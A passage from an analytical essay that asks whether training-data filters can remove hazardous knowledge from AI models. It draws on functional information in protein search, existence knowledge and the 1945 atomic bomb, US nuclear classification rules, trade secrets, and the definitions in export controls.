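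Another reply is that some jobs have very few solutions. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* discusses Axe's estimate that only one in 10⁷⁴ chains of 150 amino acids is a functional protein. That would be about 246 bits, far too rare for any random search to find. Meyer uses the estimate to argue for intelligent design, and the review rejects his argument, partly because the first functional molecules were probably short strands of RNA. But it doesn't offer a different figure for proteins of that length. Whatever the right figure is, we can infer little from the 37 bits for binding ATP about how rare the solutions to a harder problem are.

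*Evolutionary Innovations and the Organization of Protein Functions in Genotype Space* reports on more than 30,000 proteins with known structures and functions. Most functions occurred with only one structure, though some occurred with many. This is weaker support for the reply than it seems, since many different sequences can fold into the same structure. The paper also notes that the known proteins are not a random sample. A catalogue of natural proteins leaves out solutions that never arose in evolution. For example, the best ATP binder from the random library had a fold that nobody had seen in nature.

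Substitutes may also work less well than solutions that evolution has refined for millions of years. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, compared eleven RNAs that bind GTP, a relative of ATP. They found that binding ten times as tightly required about 10 more bits of information, which makes such RNAs about a thousand times rarer.

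The ATP binder had this problem at first. Smith and colleagues explain that, unlike many natural proteins, it needed a high concentration of ATP to stay folded and dissolved. Without ATP, it formed a precipitate within three days. They randomly mutated the protein, selected the copies that still bound ATP in a chemical that unfolds proteins, and after five rounds found two mutations that helped. With both, the protein stayed dissolved for at least a week, and the temperature at which half of it unfolded rose from 57.5 to 79.5 °C.

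So a poor substitute can be a starting point for a better one, as it was for Smith and colleagues, who didn't have to start again with random proteins. Functional information measures the difficulty of guessing at random, so it can greatly overstate how hard a good solution is to reach when small improvements are detectable.

### Facts that have to match something

Some facts are arbitrary but have no substitute, because they have to match something that already exists. For example, the owner of an account could have chosen almost any password, but once the account is set up, only the chosen one works. Similarly, a locksmith could have cut a lock differently, but its key has to fit the lock as it is.

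For these facts M is 1, so finding something that works is exactly as hard as specifying the original. The table compares them with the other examples.

| What someone is looking for | Bits to specify one exact answer | Bits to find any answer that works |
|---|---|---|
| An oven temperature | 8 | 3 |
| A ten-letter message about the fire | 47 | 37 |
| A password of eight random lower-case letters | 38 | 38 |
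| An 80-unit protein that binds ATP | 346 | 37 |
| A functional 150-unit protein, on Axe's estimate | 648 | 246 |

The ATP-binding protein looks much safer to delete than the password if someone needs its exact sequence. If any protein that binds ATP will do, the two are about equally hard to find by guessing, although a password is usually much easier to test. The password is safer in one respect, because a guess with seven correct letters normally fails in the same way as one with none, so nobody can improve a wrong guess step by step the way Smith and colleagues improved their protein.

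Whether a substitute can replace the original fact depends on what someone wants to do. A biologist who wants to make a cell glow could use many proteins other than the jellyfish's, but one who wants to detect the jellyfish's own gene needs to know at least part of its sequence.

The genetic code, which Crick called a frozen accident, shows how a fact can come to have no substitute. A different code might have served early life equally well. But a gene written in a different code would produce the wrong protein in an existing cell, so anyone working with that cell has to use its code.

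### What a filter would have to measure

The earlier definition of derivability can still be used for facts that have to match. A replaceable fact is derivable if the reasoner could find any solution that meets the standard E and recognize that it does. If the reasoner can only guess at random, functional information gives a rough estimate of how many guesses it would need to find one. A reasoner with relevant knowledge, such as a baker who knows that 100 °C is too cool, will usually need fewer.

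This makes the criterion harder to apply, because a developer has to say what the deleted fact is used for, decide how well a substitute would have to work, and look for other solutions in the data. If the literature records four unrelated proteins that bind ATP, deleting one achieves little.

The possibility of substitutes also affects how developers should test a filter. The unlearning experiments used randomly generated birth years, which have no substitutes, so they couldn't show whether a model would find a substitute for a missing fact. Multiple-choice exams such as WMDP have a similar limitation, because a model that has forgotten the recorded answer gets the question wrong even if it could have suggested an alternative that would work.

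Deleting a replaceable fact can still be worthwhile. Without the sequence of the ATP-binding protein, for example, someone would have to search through trillions of candidates to find a substitute. How much protection that gives depends on how hard the search is, and it may get easier.

People also have to decide whether to search at all. If no candidate works, functional information is undefined, and someone who has found nothing can't easily tell whether solutions are absent or just rare. If Keefe and Szostak had reliably tested all six trillion proteins and found none that bound ATP, they could have concluded with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in two trillion would work.

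## Knowing that something can be done

Existence knowledge is knowing that something can be done without knowing how. Someone who has searched for a solution without success can gain it by hearing only that somebody else has found one.

Knowledge that something can be done is the hardest case for P4, the premise that the hazard depends on the particulars. It can be stated in a few general words, with no technical detail, yet several people who worked on or wrote about the atomic bomb thought its most important secret was that it worked. If they were right, a filter could remove every technical particular and still leave an important part of the hazard.

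### Bostrom's types of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A summary by Convergence Analysis adds that something can be an information hazard even if no harm ever follows. Three of Bostrom's types matter here:

- **Data hazard:** specific data create a risk if they spread, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a weapon.
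- **Idea hazard:** a general idea creates a risk if it spreads, even without a detailed specification.
- **Attention hazard:** drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data increases the risk, even if they are already "known".

P4 implies that data hazards matter much more than idea hazards. Bostrom disagrees, at least for some cases. He thinks that the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer requires", though this depends heavily on what counts as suitably prepared. He also says that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to repeat it. But his paper catalogues ways that information can cause harm, and doesn't estimate how common or serious they are.

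### How existence knowledge helps

Existence knowledge can change a decision about whether to try. Suppose a bakery is considering whether to develop a loaf that stays fresh for a month. The work would cost 100 (in thousands of dollars), and the loaf would bring in 1,000 if it is possible to make one. If the bakery thinks the chance of this is p, its expected profit is

1,000p − 100.

At p = 5%, the expected profit is −50, so the project isn't worth starting. Then the bakery reads in an article that a foreign competitor has made such a loaf. The article could be mistaken, so the bakery raises p to 95% instead of 100%. The expected profit is now 850, although the article doesn't mention the ingredients and the bakery knows no more about how to make the loaf than before.

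The news contains very little information in the technical sense. Learning for certain that something with a 5% probability is true provides log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. Because the article leaves some doubt, the bakery gains slightly less:

0.95 log₂(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.95) ≈ 3.8 bits.

This is about half of what it takes to specify an oven temperature.

How much those 4 bits matter depends on what the bakery already believed. The project breaks even at p = 10%, so a bakery that started at 15% would have gone ahead without reading the article. The news is also less useful if a cheap test could settle whether the loaf is possible. If the test cost 10, even the bakery at 5% should run it, because its expected profit would be 0.05 × 900 − 10 = 35. Existence knowledge therefore matters most when the bakery can't find out whether a project works without paying for most of it.

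Knowing that something can be done can also narrow a search. Suppose the bakery has a list of ten preservatives and thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them works, with each equally likely to be the one, and a 50% chance that none does. If it tests nine and they all fail, the chance that the tenth works is only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, and the bakery might reasonably give up. But if it knows that one of the ten works, the same nine failures prove that the tenth does. In practice, the competitor's success may not tell the bakery this much, because the competitor may have used something that isn't on the list.

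The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, compares scientific research to codebreaking. He writes that the most important thing a codebreaker can know about a message is that it is not gibberish. He claims that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener doesn't explain where the figure comes from, and it can't be right in general. Even if Keefe and Szostak had known that some random proteins bind ATP, they would still have had to make and test trillions of candidates.

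### Knowing what fails

Negative results can shorten a search in the same way. If one of the ten preservatives works and the bakery tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average. Learning that a particular five don't work provides one bit of information and reduces the average to three. A list of all nine failures would provide log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, as much as the name of the one that works.

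Negative results can also discourage people from trying. A bakery that reads that all ten preservatives failed will probably not start. This could be a mistake, because a preservative that failed in one dough might work in another, or the report might be false. Wiener mentions a similar trick, in which people mix meaningless messages with real ones to confuse codebreakers.

P4 fits negative results better than existence knowledge. A record of failures is usually a list of specific materials and conditions, so a filter for technical detail can detect it. Such a list is also hard to derive if the tests were necessary, although anyone with a laboratory could repeat them.

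Withholding results also hinders legitimate users. Wiener describes how an integral equation of a type he had helped to solve came up in three unrelated military projects during the Second World War. Secrecy kept the people on each project from learning about the others' work, so solving the equation took the equivalent of three independent discoveries. He estimates the delay at six months to a year, and probably more.

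### The demonstration of 1945

The atomic bomb is the usual historical example of existence knowledge. In June 1945, two months before the United States bombed Hiroshima, a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that if the United States delayed a demonstration of the bomb, other countries would enter an arms race without definite knowledge that the "thing does work". But they also thought that the basic science was common knowledge and that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years.

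According to the chemist Thorfin Hogness in the University of Chicago Magazine, some scientists on the project wanted never to explode a bomb, even as an experiment, so that other countries might assume it had failed. Others replied that the secret would get out anyway and that the government had to account for two billion dollars. About three months after Hiroshima, Hogness wrote that the greatest secret, that "the bomb is successful", was already public. Wiener also considered this the greatest secret, as does the historian Steven Shapin (2021) in *Loose Talk*. Shapin notes that many Allied and German scientists had believed that a fission weapon was impossible, or at least too expensive to develop in wartime, which corresponds to a low p in the bakery example.

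The Soviet response is the best evidence that the demonstration changed a decision. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* reports that Stalin authorized research in September 1942 to see whether a bomb was feasible. Soviet intelligence gave the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, a clear picture of American progress. Yet Stalin made the project a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima, and he set up a Special Committee on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing. David Holloway's *Stalin and the bomb* (1994) also dates the crash programme to after Hiroshima.

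The timing is striking because the Soviet Union already had a lot of secret information about the American project before Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked. But Hiroshima also showed what the bomb did to a city and that the United States was willing to use it. Either of these could have made a bomb seem more valuable to Stalin, whatever he thought of the chances of building one. The war was also ending, which freed people and money for other work. So there is good evidence that the demonstration mattered, but it is less clear that it mattered because it proved a bomb was feasible.

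The Soviet case is much weaker evidence that knowing a bomb was possible narrowed the search. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and the Franck committee had guessed that other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years. But an article in the New York Review of Books points out that Kurchatov had received detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs and chose to follow the Manhattan Project's route. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports Holloway's view that espionage saved the Soviet programme months or even years. The American government had also published an account of the project, the Smyth Report, which the Nuclear Museum dates to 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. Nobody can tell how quickly Soviet scientists would have succeeded knowing only that a bomb was possible.

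Knowing that an atomic bomb could be built did not make it easy to predict when another country would build one. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict accurately when the Soviet Union would get the bomb.

The Manhattan Project shows that a country can start without existence knowledge. Franck and colleagues write that the main motive was knowing that German scientists were working on the same weapon. Such a threat raises the value of success. If the long-lasting loaf were worth 5,000 to the bakery instead of 1,000, a 5% chance would have an expected value of 250, and the bakery would start at once.

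### Engineering as the main obstacle

The main argument against giving existence knowledge so much weight is that building the bomb was harder than knowing that it was possible. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a peak workforce of about 130,000 and compares the project's size to that of the American car industry. According to Shapin, President Truman said in September 1945 that there was no "precious secret" to steal. Two months later, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the United States should protect its production methods, which scientists or diplomats could not send abroad as formulas.

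Hogness partly agreed. He thought the greatest secret was out, but that the need for industrial capacity and technical expertise would hold other countries back. He wrote that the United States could conceivably give them all its basic science without bringing their first bomb forward by a day.

Graham (2025) argues in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* that the physics was relatively simple and the real difficulties were in fields such as engineering, chemistry and metallurgy. She claims that the Smyth Report largely left these fields out to mislead other countries. The physicist Frank von Hippel disputed this in a published reply, saying that the report was accurate and that officials had left out what they thought they could still keep secret. But he agreed that other countries had to fill in the details themselves.

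Shapin relates this debate to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. Ryle held that nobody can derive know-how from knowledge of facts. If he was right, part of the obstacle was practical skill that people couldn't write down, so a text filter can't remove it.

The engineering argument seems right, but existence knowledge can still matter. The more the engineering costs, the more likely success must be before a project is worth starting. If developing the loaf cost 500 instead of 100, the bakery would need a 50% chance of success to break even, instead of 10%. An expensive project may therefore depend more on proof that it can work, even though that proof provides a smaller share of what the project needs. This makes P4 about half right for the atomic bomb. Nobody could build one without the particulars and the skills,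 but the demonstration may have helped persuade a government to pay for them. It would have made little difference to a small group that could never have afforded one.

### George Dantzig's homework

Another popular example comes from mathematics. In his first year as a doctoral student at Berkeley, George Dantzig arrived late to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's class and copied down two problems from the blackboard, assuming they were homework. In *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986), he recalls apologizing for taking a few days over them, because they "seemed to be a little harder to do than usual". About six weeks later, Neyman woke him early on a Sunday to say he wanted to publish one of the solutions. *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024) confirms that both problems were open questions in mathematical statistics.

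People often tell this story to show that believing a problem has a solution makes it easier to solve. INFORMS, a society for operations research, quotes Dantzig as saying that if he had known the problems were famous and unsolved, he probably would not have thought positively. But in the interview, Dantzig gives this as the moral of a minister's sermon about him, and he doesn't say whether he agreed.

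The story is weak evidence for other reasons too. It is a single case, remembered because Dantzig succeeded, and we don't hear about students who mistook an open problem for homework and failed to solve it. Dantzig was also unusually well prepared. He says that his father gave him more than ten thousand geometry problems while he was at school, and that solving them did more than anything else to develop his analytical ability. The statistician Abraham Wald later reached the main result of the second problem independently, so solving it didn't require the mistaken belief.

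Even if the belief did help, it was stronger than just knowing that a solution exists. A homework problem normally has a solution that a student can find in a few days using methods from the course. That rules out many approaches, whereas Hiroshima showed only that a very large and expensive project could succeed.

### What a filter can do about it

Existence knowledge is very hard to filter out of training data. A single sentence can express it, and for any famous technology that sentence appears in school textbooks, newspapers, novels and films. Shapin notes that the Smyth Report alone sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Text filters generally look for technical detail, so they would let most of these sentences through. To catch them all, a developer would have to delete a large part of ordinary twentieth-century history. Even then, a model could infer the missing fact from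 what remained. For example, a treaty limiting a weapon is evidence that the weapon can be built.

Removing well-known possibilities from the training data would also achieve little, because the user, not the model, usually decides whether to start a project. Almost everyone who might ask about a famous technology already knows that it exists and can include those 4 bits of information in a prompt.

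Obscure possibilities are different. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm must search among countless options for the most effective one, so drawing attention to a few especially potent options could help a great deal. A model trained on thousands of specialist papers might point out such options to a user who had never heard of them. If only a handful of papers record a possibility, a filter could remove them with little loss to other users. But the developer would have to recognize those papers, which may not contain any alarming detail. A capable model might also work out from general principles that something is possible, even if it couldn't derive the exact materials or sequence that someone used.

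A conspicuous gap might also suggest that something is important. Bostrom writes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to suppress it. The US Atomic Energy Commission faced this problem when physicists with no connection to the bomb project began to publish popular articles about it. Shapin explains that censoring an article would have confirmed that it contained real secrets, so the commission's standard response became "no comment". Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government made the same mistake when it tried to suppress drawings of the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a writer without a security clearance.

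A training filter could create the same problem. If a model answers detailed questions about every neighbouring topic but fails on one, a user may guess that the developer removed it, and comparing the model with an unfiltered one would make the gap easier to notice. The risk is probably modest, because models lack many facts for ordinary reasons and the user would need to know where to look. Some users might instead conclude that nobody has done the thing, which is what the scientists who opposed any test hoped other governments would believe. A developer could make the gaps harder to interpret by also removing some harmless material, but legitimate users would then lose even more useful knowledge.

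## How nuclear secrecy sorts facts of nature from techniques

For about eighty years, the US government has been deciding which nuclear knowledge to keep secret. Its rules are probably the longest-running attempt to separate basic science from technical detail, so they are a useful test of the premises that hazardous knowledge divides into principles and particulars (P1) and that a filter could tell them apart (P5).

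### Ridenour's two numbers

In February 1946 the physicist Louis Ridenour told a Senate committee that people were using the word "secret" in two senses. If he thought of a number and kept it to himself, nobody could learn it unless he told them. If he knew the critical mass of uranium-235 and kept that to himself, other people could still find it. His silence, he said, "cannot keep you in ignorance". In the terms defined earlier, the number is report-only and the critical mass is discoverable.

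Ridenour had already divided secrets into operational, scientific and technical ones in an article for Fortune in 1945. Quist (1993), in *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work by a classification officer at Oak Ridge, reduces these to two types. A subjective secret exists because somebody decided something, such as when and where to invade. An objective secret is something that other people could find out for themselves. Quist's chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* gives five characteristics of each:

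| | Subjective secret | Objective secret |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A few words, so it is easy to steal and pass on | Usually a long report |
| Who can understand it | Almost anyone | Usually only other scientists |
| Whether it is arbitrary | Yes, so an adversary has to steal it | No, so others can find it if they ask the right question |
| Whether it can change | Yes, almost until the last moment | No, because a fact of nature has only one value |
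| How long it stays secret | Not long, because the event itself reveals it | Possibly a long time, if finding it takes a lot of work |

These characteristics don't always go together. Ridenour's own example of a scientific secret is a single number, which is as easy to pass on as the date of an invasion. The gene for green fluorescent protein is even harder to classify. It is an arbitrary result of evolution, but anyone who has the jellyfish can find the gene without stealing the information. Quist assumes that outsiders can't discover arbitrary facts independently, which is true of a general's decisions but often false of the results of evolution.

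Ridenour and Quist therefore ask whether an outsider could discover a fact, not whether anyone could derive it. Their outsider is another country, with its own scientists and laboratories. Such a country could discover many facts that a model without a laboratory could not, so a filter might keep these facts from the model more completely than a government could keep them from a rival.

Even a rival with good laboratories can fail to find a discoverable fact. In 1940, American scientists withheld several papers on nuclear fission without any urging from the government. One reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist, in a companion volume on the history of classification, thinks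 the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Nobody can know this, and the programme had other difficulties. But this is plausibly a case where withholding one measurable fact was worthwhile, because publishing it would have corrected a rival's mistake.

### Techniques and Groves's "other ways"

Technical information, such as the design of a weapon, doesn't fit either column exactly. Like scientific information, it usually takes a long report to describe and an expert to understand. But a technique is not a fact of nature, because people can improve it and several techniques would usually achieve much the same thing. Quist nevertheless counts technical information as objective, because it raises most of the same classification problems as scientific information. He adds that a technique is permanent in one respect, since anyone who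 follows the same procedure will get the same result.

Unlike Quist, the derivability proposal would group techniques with contingent facts, because it treats the exact procedure someone used as more like the date of an invasion than a law of nature. Quist's choice makes more sense if an adversary only needs a procedure that works, and the proposal's if the adversary needs that exact one.

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought that a procedure that works would be enough. In October 1945 he told a House committee that the project's secrets fell into three classes:

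- established scientific facts, which "were not secret at all";
- the solutions to hundreds of practical problems, such as how to purify metals and handle difficult products safely; and
- the ingenuity and skill of American workers and managers, which he considered the biggest class.

He said of the practical problems, "There are other ways to do this. We hit one way." He thought other nations could solve them too if they had the money, labor, time and scientific organization, and called it "merely a case of relative speed".

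This is functional equivalence applied to engineering, so secrecy protects only the work of finding a solution, though that can still be a lot of protection. Suppose a bakery's long-lasting loaf depends on solving 300 small problems, each of which takes a team two months. A competitor with 20 teams would need 300 × 2 / 20 = 30 months. With the bakery's notes, each problem might take half a month, for a total of 7.5 months. Keeping the notes secret therefore delays the competitor by 22.5 months, even if all its solutions differ from the bakery's.

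Quist compares Groves's classes to three layers of protection, which cover the science, the techniques that exploit it, and the skills and materials needed to carry out those techniques. He says the two schemes are consistent, but they differ on the science, because Quist's first layer protects the scientific secret, whereas Groves said that the established facts had never been secret.

Ridenour also doubted that scientific facts were worth protecting. Since nobody could conceal them forever, he wanted the United States to rely on "security by achievement", letting its scientists share information freely so that they stayed ahead. He thought weapon designs also needed some concealment, to preserve surprise and make countermeasures harder. His argument resembles P3, the premise that removing what others can recover has large downsides and little benefit. In 1971, the Department of Defense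 adopted or at least seriously considered a similar policy for fields where the United States led the world and needed to stay ahead.

### From "basic scientific information" to Restricted Data

Congress considered writing the distinction between science and technique into law. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 proposed "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and "maximum liberality in dissemination of related technical information", according to *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a short history from the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge. A separate section allowed anyone to circulate basic scientific information in certain fields. Quist says the bill would have restricted technical information, though its statement of purpose suggests McMahon wanted to restrict it as little as possible.

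Congress dropped that section before the bill became law in August 1946. Quist reports that the two kinds of information proved difficult to separate, and that Congress came to see atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science as largely inseparable. This is some evidence against P1 and P5, but politics also influenced the decision. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada broke early in 1946, and members of Congress worried that the existing espionage law was too weak. They may have had little interest in drawing a careful line even if one was available.

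The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* instead defined a category called "restricted data" by subject. It covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except for data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. The definition doesn't distinguish facts of nature from techniques. In filtering terms, Congress removed the whole topic and left officials to restore the harmless parts. When Congress replaced the Act in 1954, it kept nearly the same definition but made release easier. The Commission previously had to find that publishing data would not adversely affect national security, but now had to find only that it posed no "undue risk".

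Lawyers and officials describe Restricted Data as "born classified", because information that meets the definition is classified from the moment someone produces it. This applies even to a private person who works something out without government help. Quist points out that people could in theory originate Restricted Data that they were then not allowed to possess. The law therefore covers newly derived facts, which the derivability proposal would not filter. Officials seem to apply the law to private work sparingly. Under the current regulation, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing and with a public notice. Quist dates the first such decision under the regulation to 2001.

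The current criteria are closer to the line that McMahon wanted. eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the online text of the regulation as of August 2026, presumes that basic science is unclassified, including mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. It also gives more specific presumptions, several of which form rough pairs:

| Officials presume this is unclassified | Officials presume this is Restricted Data |
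|---|---|
| General descriptions of how plants produce nuclear materials, and the theory behind them | Details of the critical steps or components in those processes |
| Physical and chemical properties of uranium and plutonium under standard conditions | Properties of materials under the conditions in a nuclear explosion, if they are mainly useful only for weapons |
| Civilian power reactors, apart from enrichment technology | Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors don't share or need |
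| The time, place and approximate yield of US nuclear tests | Specific weapon yields and deployments that matter for military use |

The pair about production processes looks very much like the distinction between principles and particulars, but the pair about materials doesn't, because a metal's properties are facts of nature both at room temperature and inside an explosion. Officials treat these properties differently because those at room temperature have many uses, while those inside an explosion have hardly any use outside weapons. Similarly, information about a reactor component may be open because civilian plants also need it, not because it is more general or easier to derive.

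To decide whether new information is Restricted Data, an official starts from these presumptions and then weighs seven criteria, such as whether the information would significantly help an adversary to develop nuclear weapons and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains about the need to classify the information, the official can't classify it.

One of the criteria comes close to derivability. Under it, information is a poor candidate for classification if it is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would make the whole system less credible. An expert can derive something readily apparent with very little effort, so in the notation used earlier, the regulation sets a small budget t. A result that would take a team of experts six months to calculate is derivable but not readily apparent, so this criterion gives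 no reason to release it.

Applying even the clearest of these presumptions requires judgment. Separating the critical steps of a process from the routine ones requires an understanding of the process, whether an official or a classifier program does it. Officials also decide on one piece of information at a time, while a developer has to apply the rule automatically to billions of passages.

### When the parts are harmless

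Under US secrecy rules, officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the separate items don't reveal. This rule is in Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009 and which Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reprints. The order covers classified information other than Restricted Data.

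A surprise party can be given away in the same way. A restaurant booking for twelve, a friend's train ticket and a cake order are each unremarkable, but someone who sees all three and knows whose birthday it is can probably guess that a party is planned.

Conditional complexity, K(x | y), makes the idea exact. Let x be a record of 1,000 coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, and let a be another record of the same length. Make a third string, b, by writing 0 wherever x and a agree and 1 wherever they differ. Then

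- K(x | a) ≈ 1,000 bits,
- K(x | b) ≈ 1,000 bits, and
- K(x | a, b) ≈ 0.

Neither a nor b alone gives any information about x, but anyone with both can reconstruct x immediately. A developer who tested a and b separately would conclude that both were harmless.

A reasoner with unlimited time and access to everything public would gain nothing from a compilation, because it could put the parts together itself. The doctrine makes sense because real readers are limited and have to find the relevant items and notice the connection. A million documents contain about 500 billion possible pairs. A language model may have read all those documents in training, so it could have an advantage over a person who would have to search for them.

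This is a problem for any filter that scores documents one at a time, because the sensitive relationship may not appear in any single document. Deleting a review article that puts the pieces together leaves the pieces in the training set, so the developer would have to delete one of the pieces. In the example, deleting either a or b protects x equally well, so it makes sense to delete whichever one fewer people need for other purposes.

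Quist distinguishes compilations that only collect existing material from those to which the compiler has added something of substance. The best-known dispute over a compilation involved the second kind. In 1979 the government obtained a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article, which he had pieced together from public sources. The injunction delayed the article but couldn't stop other people from reaching similar conclusions, and the government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

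### Trade secrets and independent discovery

Trade secret law protects many of the things that the derivability proposal would not filter out. Quist explains that it covers only objective secrets, such as manufacturing processes and the formula for Coca-Cola. The 1939 *Restatement of the Law of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, excludes "single or ephemeral events" in a business from trade secrets, such as the amount of a secret bid or the launch date of a new model.

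So a company can get legal protection for a recipe that a competitor could rediscover, but not for a launch date that nobody outside the company could work out. Quist suggests two reasons. A company can usually keep a launch date secret without the law's help, because few people know it and it doesn't need to stay secret for long, whereas many employees may learn a recipe over the years. A court can also put a price on a recipe more easily, since somebody spent time and money developing it. Quist cites an article that argues that effort, expense and innovation are the only rational basis for treating the two differently.

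The law gives the owner of a recipe a remedy against theft, but not a monopoly. A competitor who does the work of developing the same recipe independently can use it.

These reasons are commercial, so they don't show that a safety filter should follow the same rule. But they undermine the assumption that protecting knowledge that others could rediscover achieves little. A recipe that took three years to develop is worth protecting because a competitor who stole it could avoid spending that time.

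### Withholding facts and deleting them

Secrecy law and trade secret law both protect even facts that others could derive, because deriving them takes time. The 2009 executive order is fairly explicit that this protection is temporary. It normally requires a declassification date, ten years ahead by default and at most 25, with an exception for key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction.

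A developer could delete derivable facts for the same reason, to make a model work to recover them. The delay could be as long as it would be for a country if recovering a fact requires experiments, but a model might need only minutes if calculation is enough, and later models will probably need less. Delay is therefore a much better argument for deleting discoverable facts than for deleting derivable ones.

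The comparison with secrecy law also has a more basic limit. Classification withholds unpublished facts from everyone who lacks permission to see them, while a filter removes facts that are usually already published from one model's training data.

Officials mostly assume that published facts can no longer be kept secret. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, another of Quist's chapters, gives three requirements for classifying information: it must belong to a classifiable area, the government must be able to control it, and its disclosure must threaten national security. Officials judge control by asking whether adversaries already know the information or can readily obtain it. Under the executive order, an agency can reclassify information it has released only if it meets strict conditions, including that it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to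 it. A developer who followed these rules would delete almost nothing from a training set, because nearly everything in it is already in circulation.

But a filter can work even if the deleted paper is in every university library, as long as nobody gives the paper to the model. Wrongly deleting a result also does less harm than wrongly classifying it, because outside scientists can still look it up. This is a reason for developers to delete more freely than governments classify.

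Deletion also achieves less, since anyone who can find and understand the paper doesn't need the model. Quist's first two characteristics help identify where a filter is likely to be most useful. A user who finds a short fact that almost anyone can understand can use it directly. If the information is spread across long reports that only specialists can follow, publication alone doesn't make it available to most people, but a model that had learned it could explain it to them.

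## How export controls separate general principles from specific technology

Export law controls know-how as well as goods, because banning the sale of a machine achieves little if anyone can send the plans abroad. Under EU law, e-mailing controlled technical information to someone outside the EU, or describing it to them over the telephone, is an export. If the law had no exceptions, an engineering lecturer might need a licence to answer a foreign student's question. Lawmakers therefore had to separate ordinary science from the technology they wanted to control, which is close to what P5 requires of a filter.

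Many of the rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and write those lists into their own laws. The United States has separate regulations for arms and dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the dual-use regulations.

### Four tests

The US arms regulations control "technical data" about weapons, but eCFR's *Technical data*, the text in force in August 2026, excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". This exclusion doesn't quite match the distinction between principles and particulars, because what is commonly taught isn't always what a reasoner could derive. Physics courses cover the gravitational constant, which nobody can derive, while many minor theorems are easy to prove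 but appear in no course. The same paragraph also excludes basic marketing information about what a weapon does, which leaves much of the knowledge about what weapons exist uncontrolled.

Another test is the purpose of the work. The General Technology Note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) exempts "basic scientific research" from controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which replaced the EU's control list, defines this as work done mainly to learn about the "fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts" and not primarily directed at a practical goal. (The EU published a further update in November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).) Observable facts can be very specific, so a biologist who sequences a jellyfish gene out of curiosity is doing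 basic research. An engineer who proves a general theorem in order to improve a product may not be, because the work has a practical goal.

The General Technology Note also exempts information that is public. Under the EU definition, technology is in the public domain if someone has made it available without restricting its further circulation, and copyright doesn't count as a restriction.

The US dual-use rules extend this exemption to some unpublished results. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. It defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared, and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. Applied research can therefore qualify.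 The exemption is based on NSDD-189, a 1985 directive from President Ronald Reagan that Berkeley Lab cites in its staff guidance. Under the directive, the government should normally restrict federally funded fundamental research only by classifying it.

The exemption can apply or lapse without any change in the content. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. But if a company decides to keep a result to itself, that result becomes subject to the regulations. The exemption also covers only what the research produces. If a manufacturer lends a university a confidential process description for a study, the description doesn't become exempt just because the study is fundamental research.

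The remaining test is the most technical. The General Technology Note controls technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item. In ordinary English this would include almost everything a factory does, but BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* limit the word to the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. The definition includes an example:

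- The government controls product X if it operates at 400 MHz or above.
- With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach at most 399 MHz.
- With A, B, C, D and E together, it can reach 400 MHz or more.

Only D and E are "required". A manufacturer of the controlled product may need A, B and C just as much, but those three are enough on their own to make the uncontrolled version, so they are not controlled.

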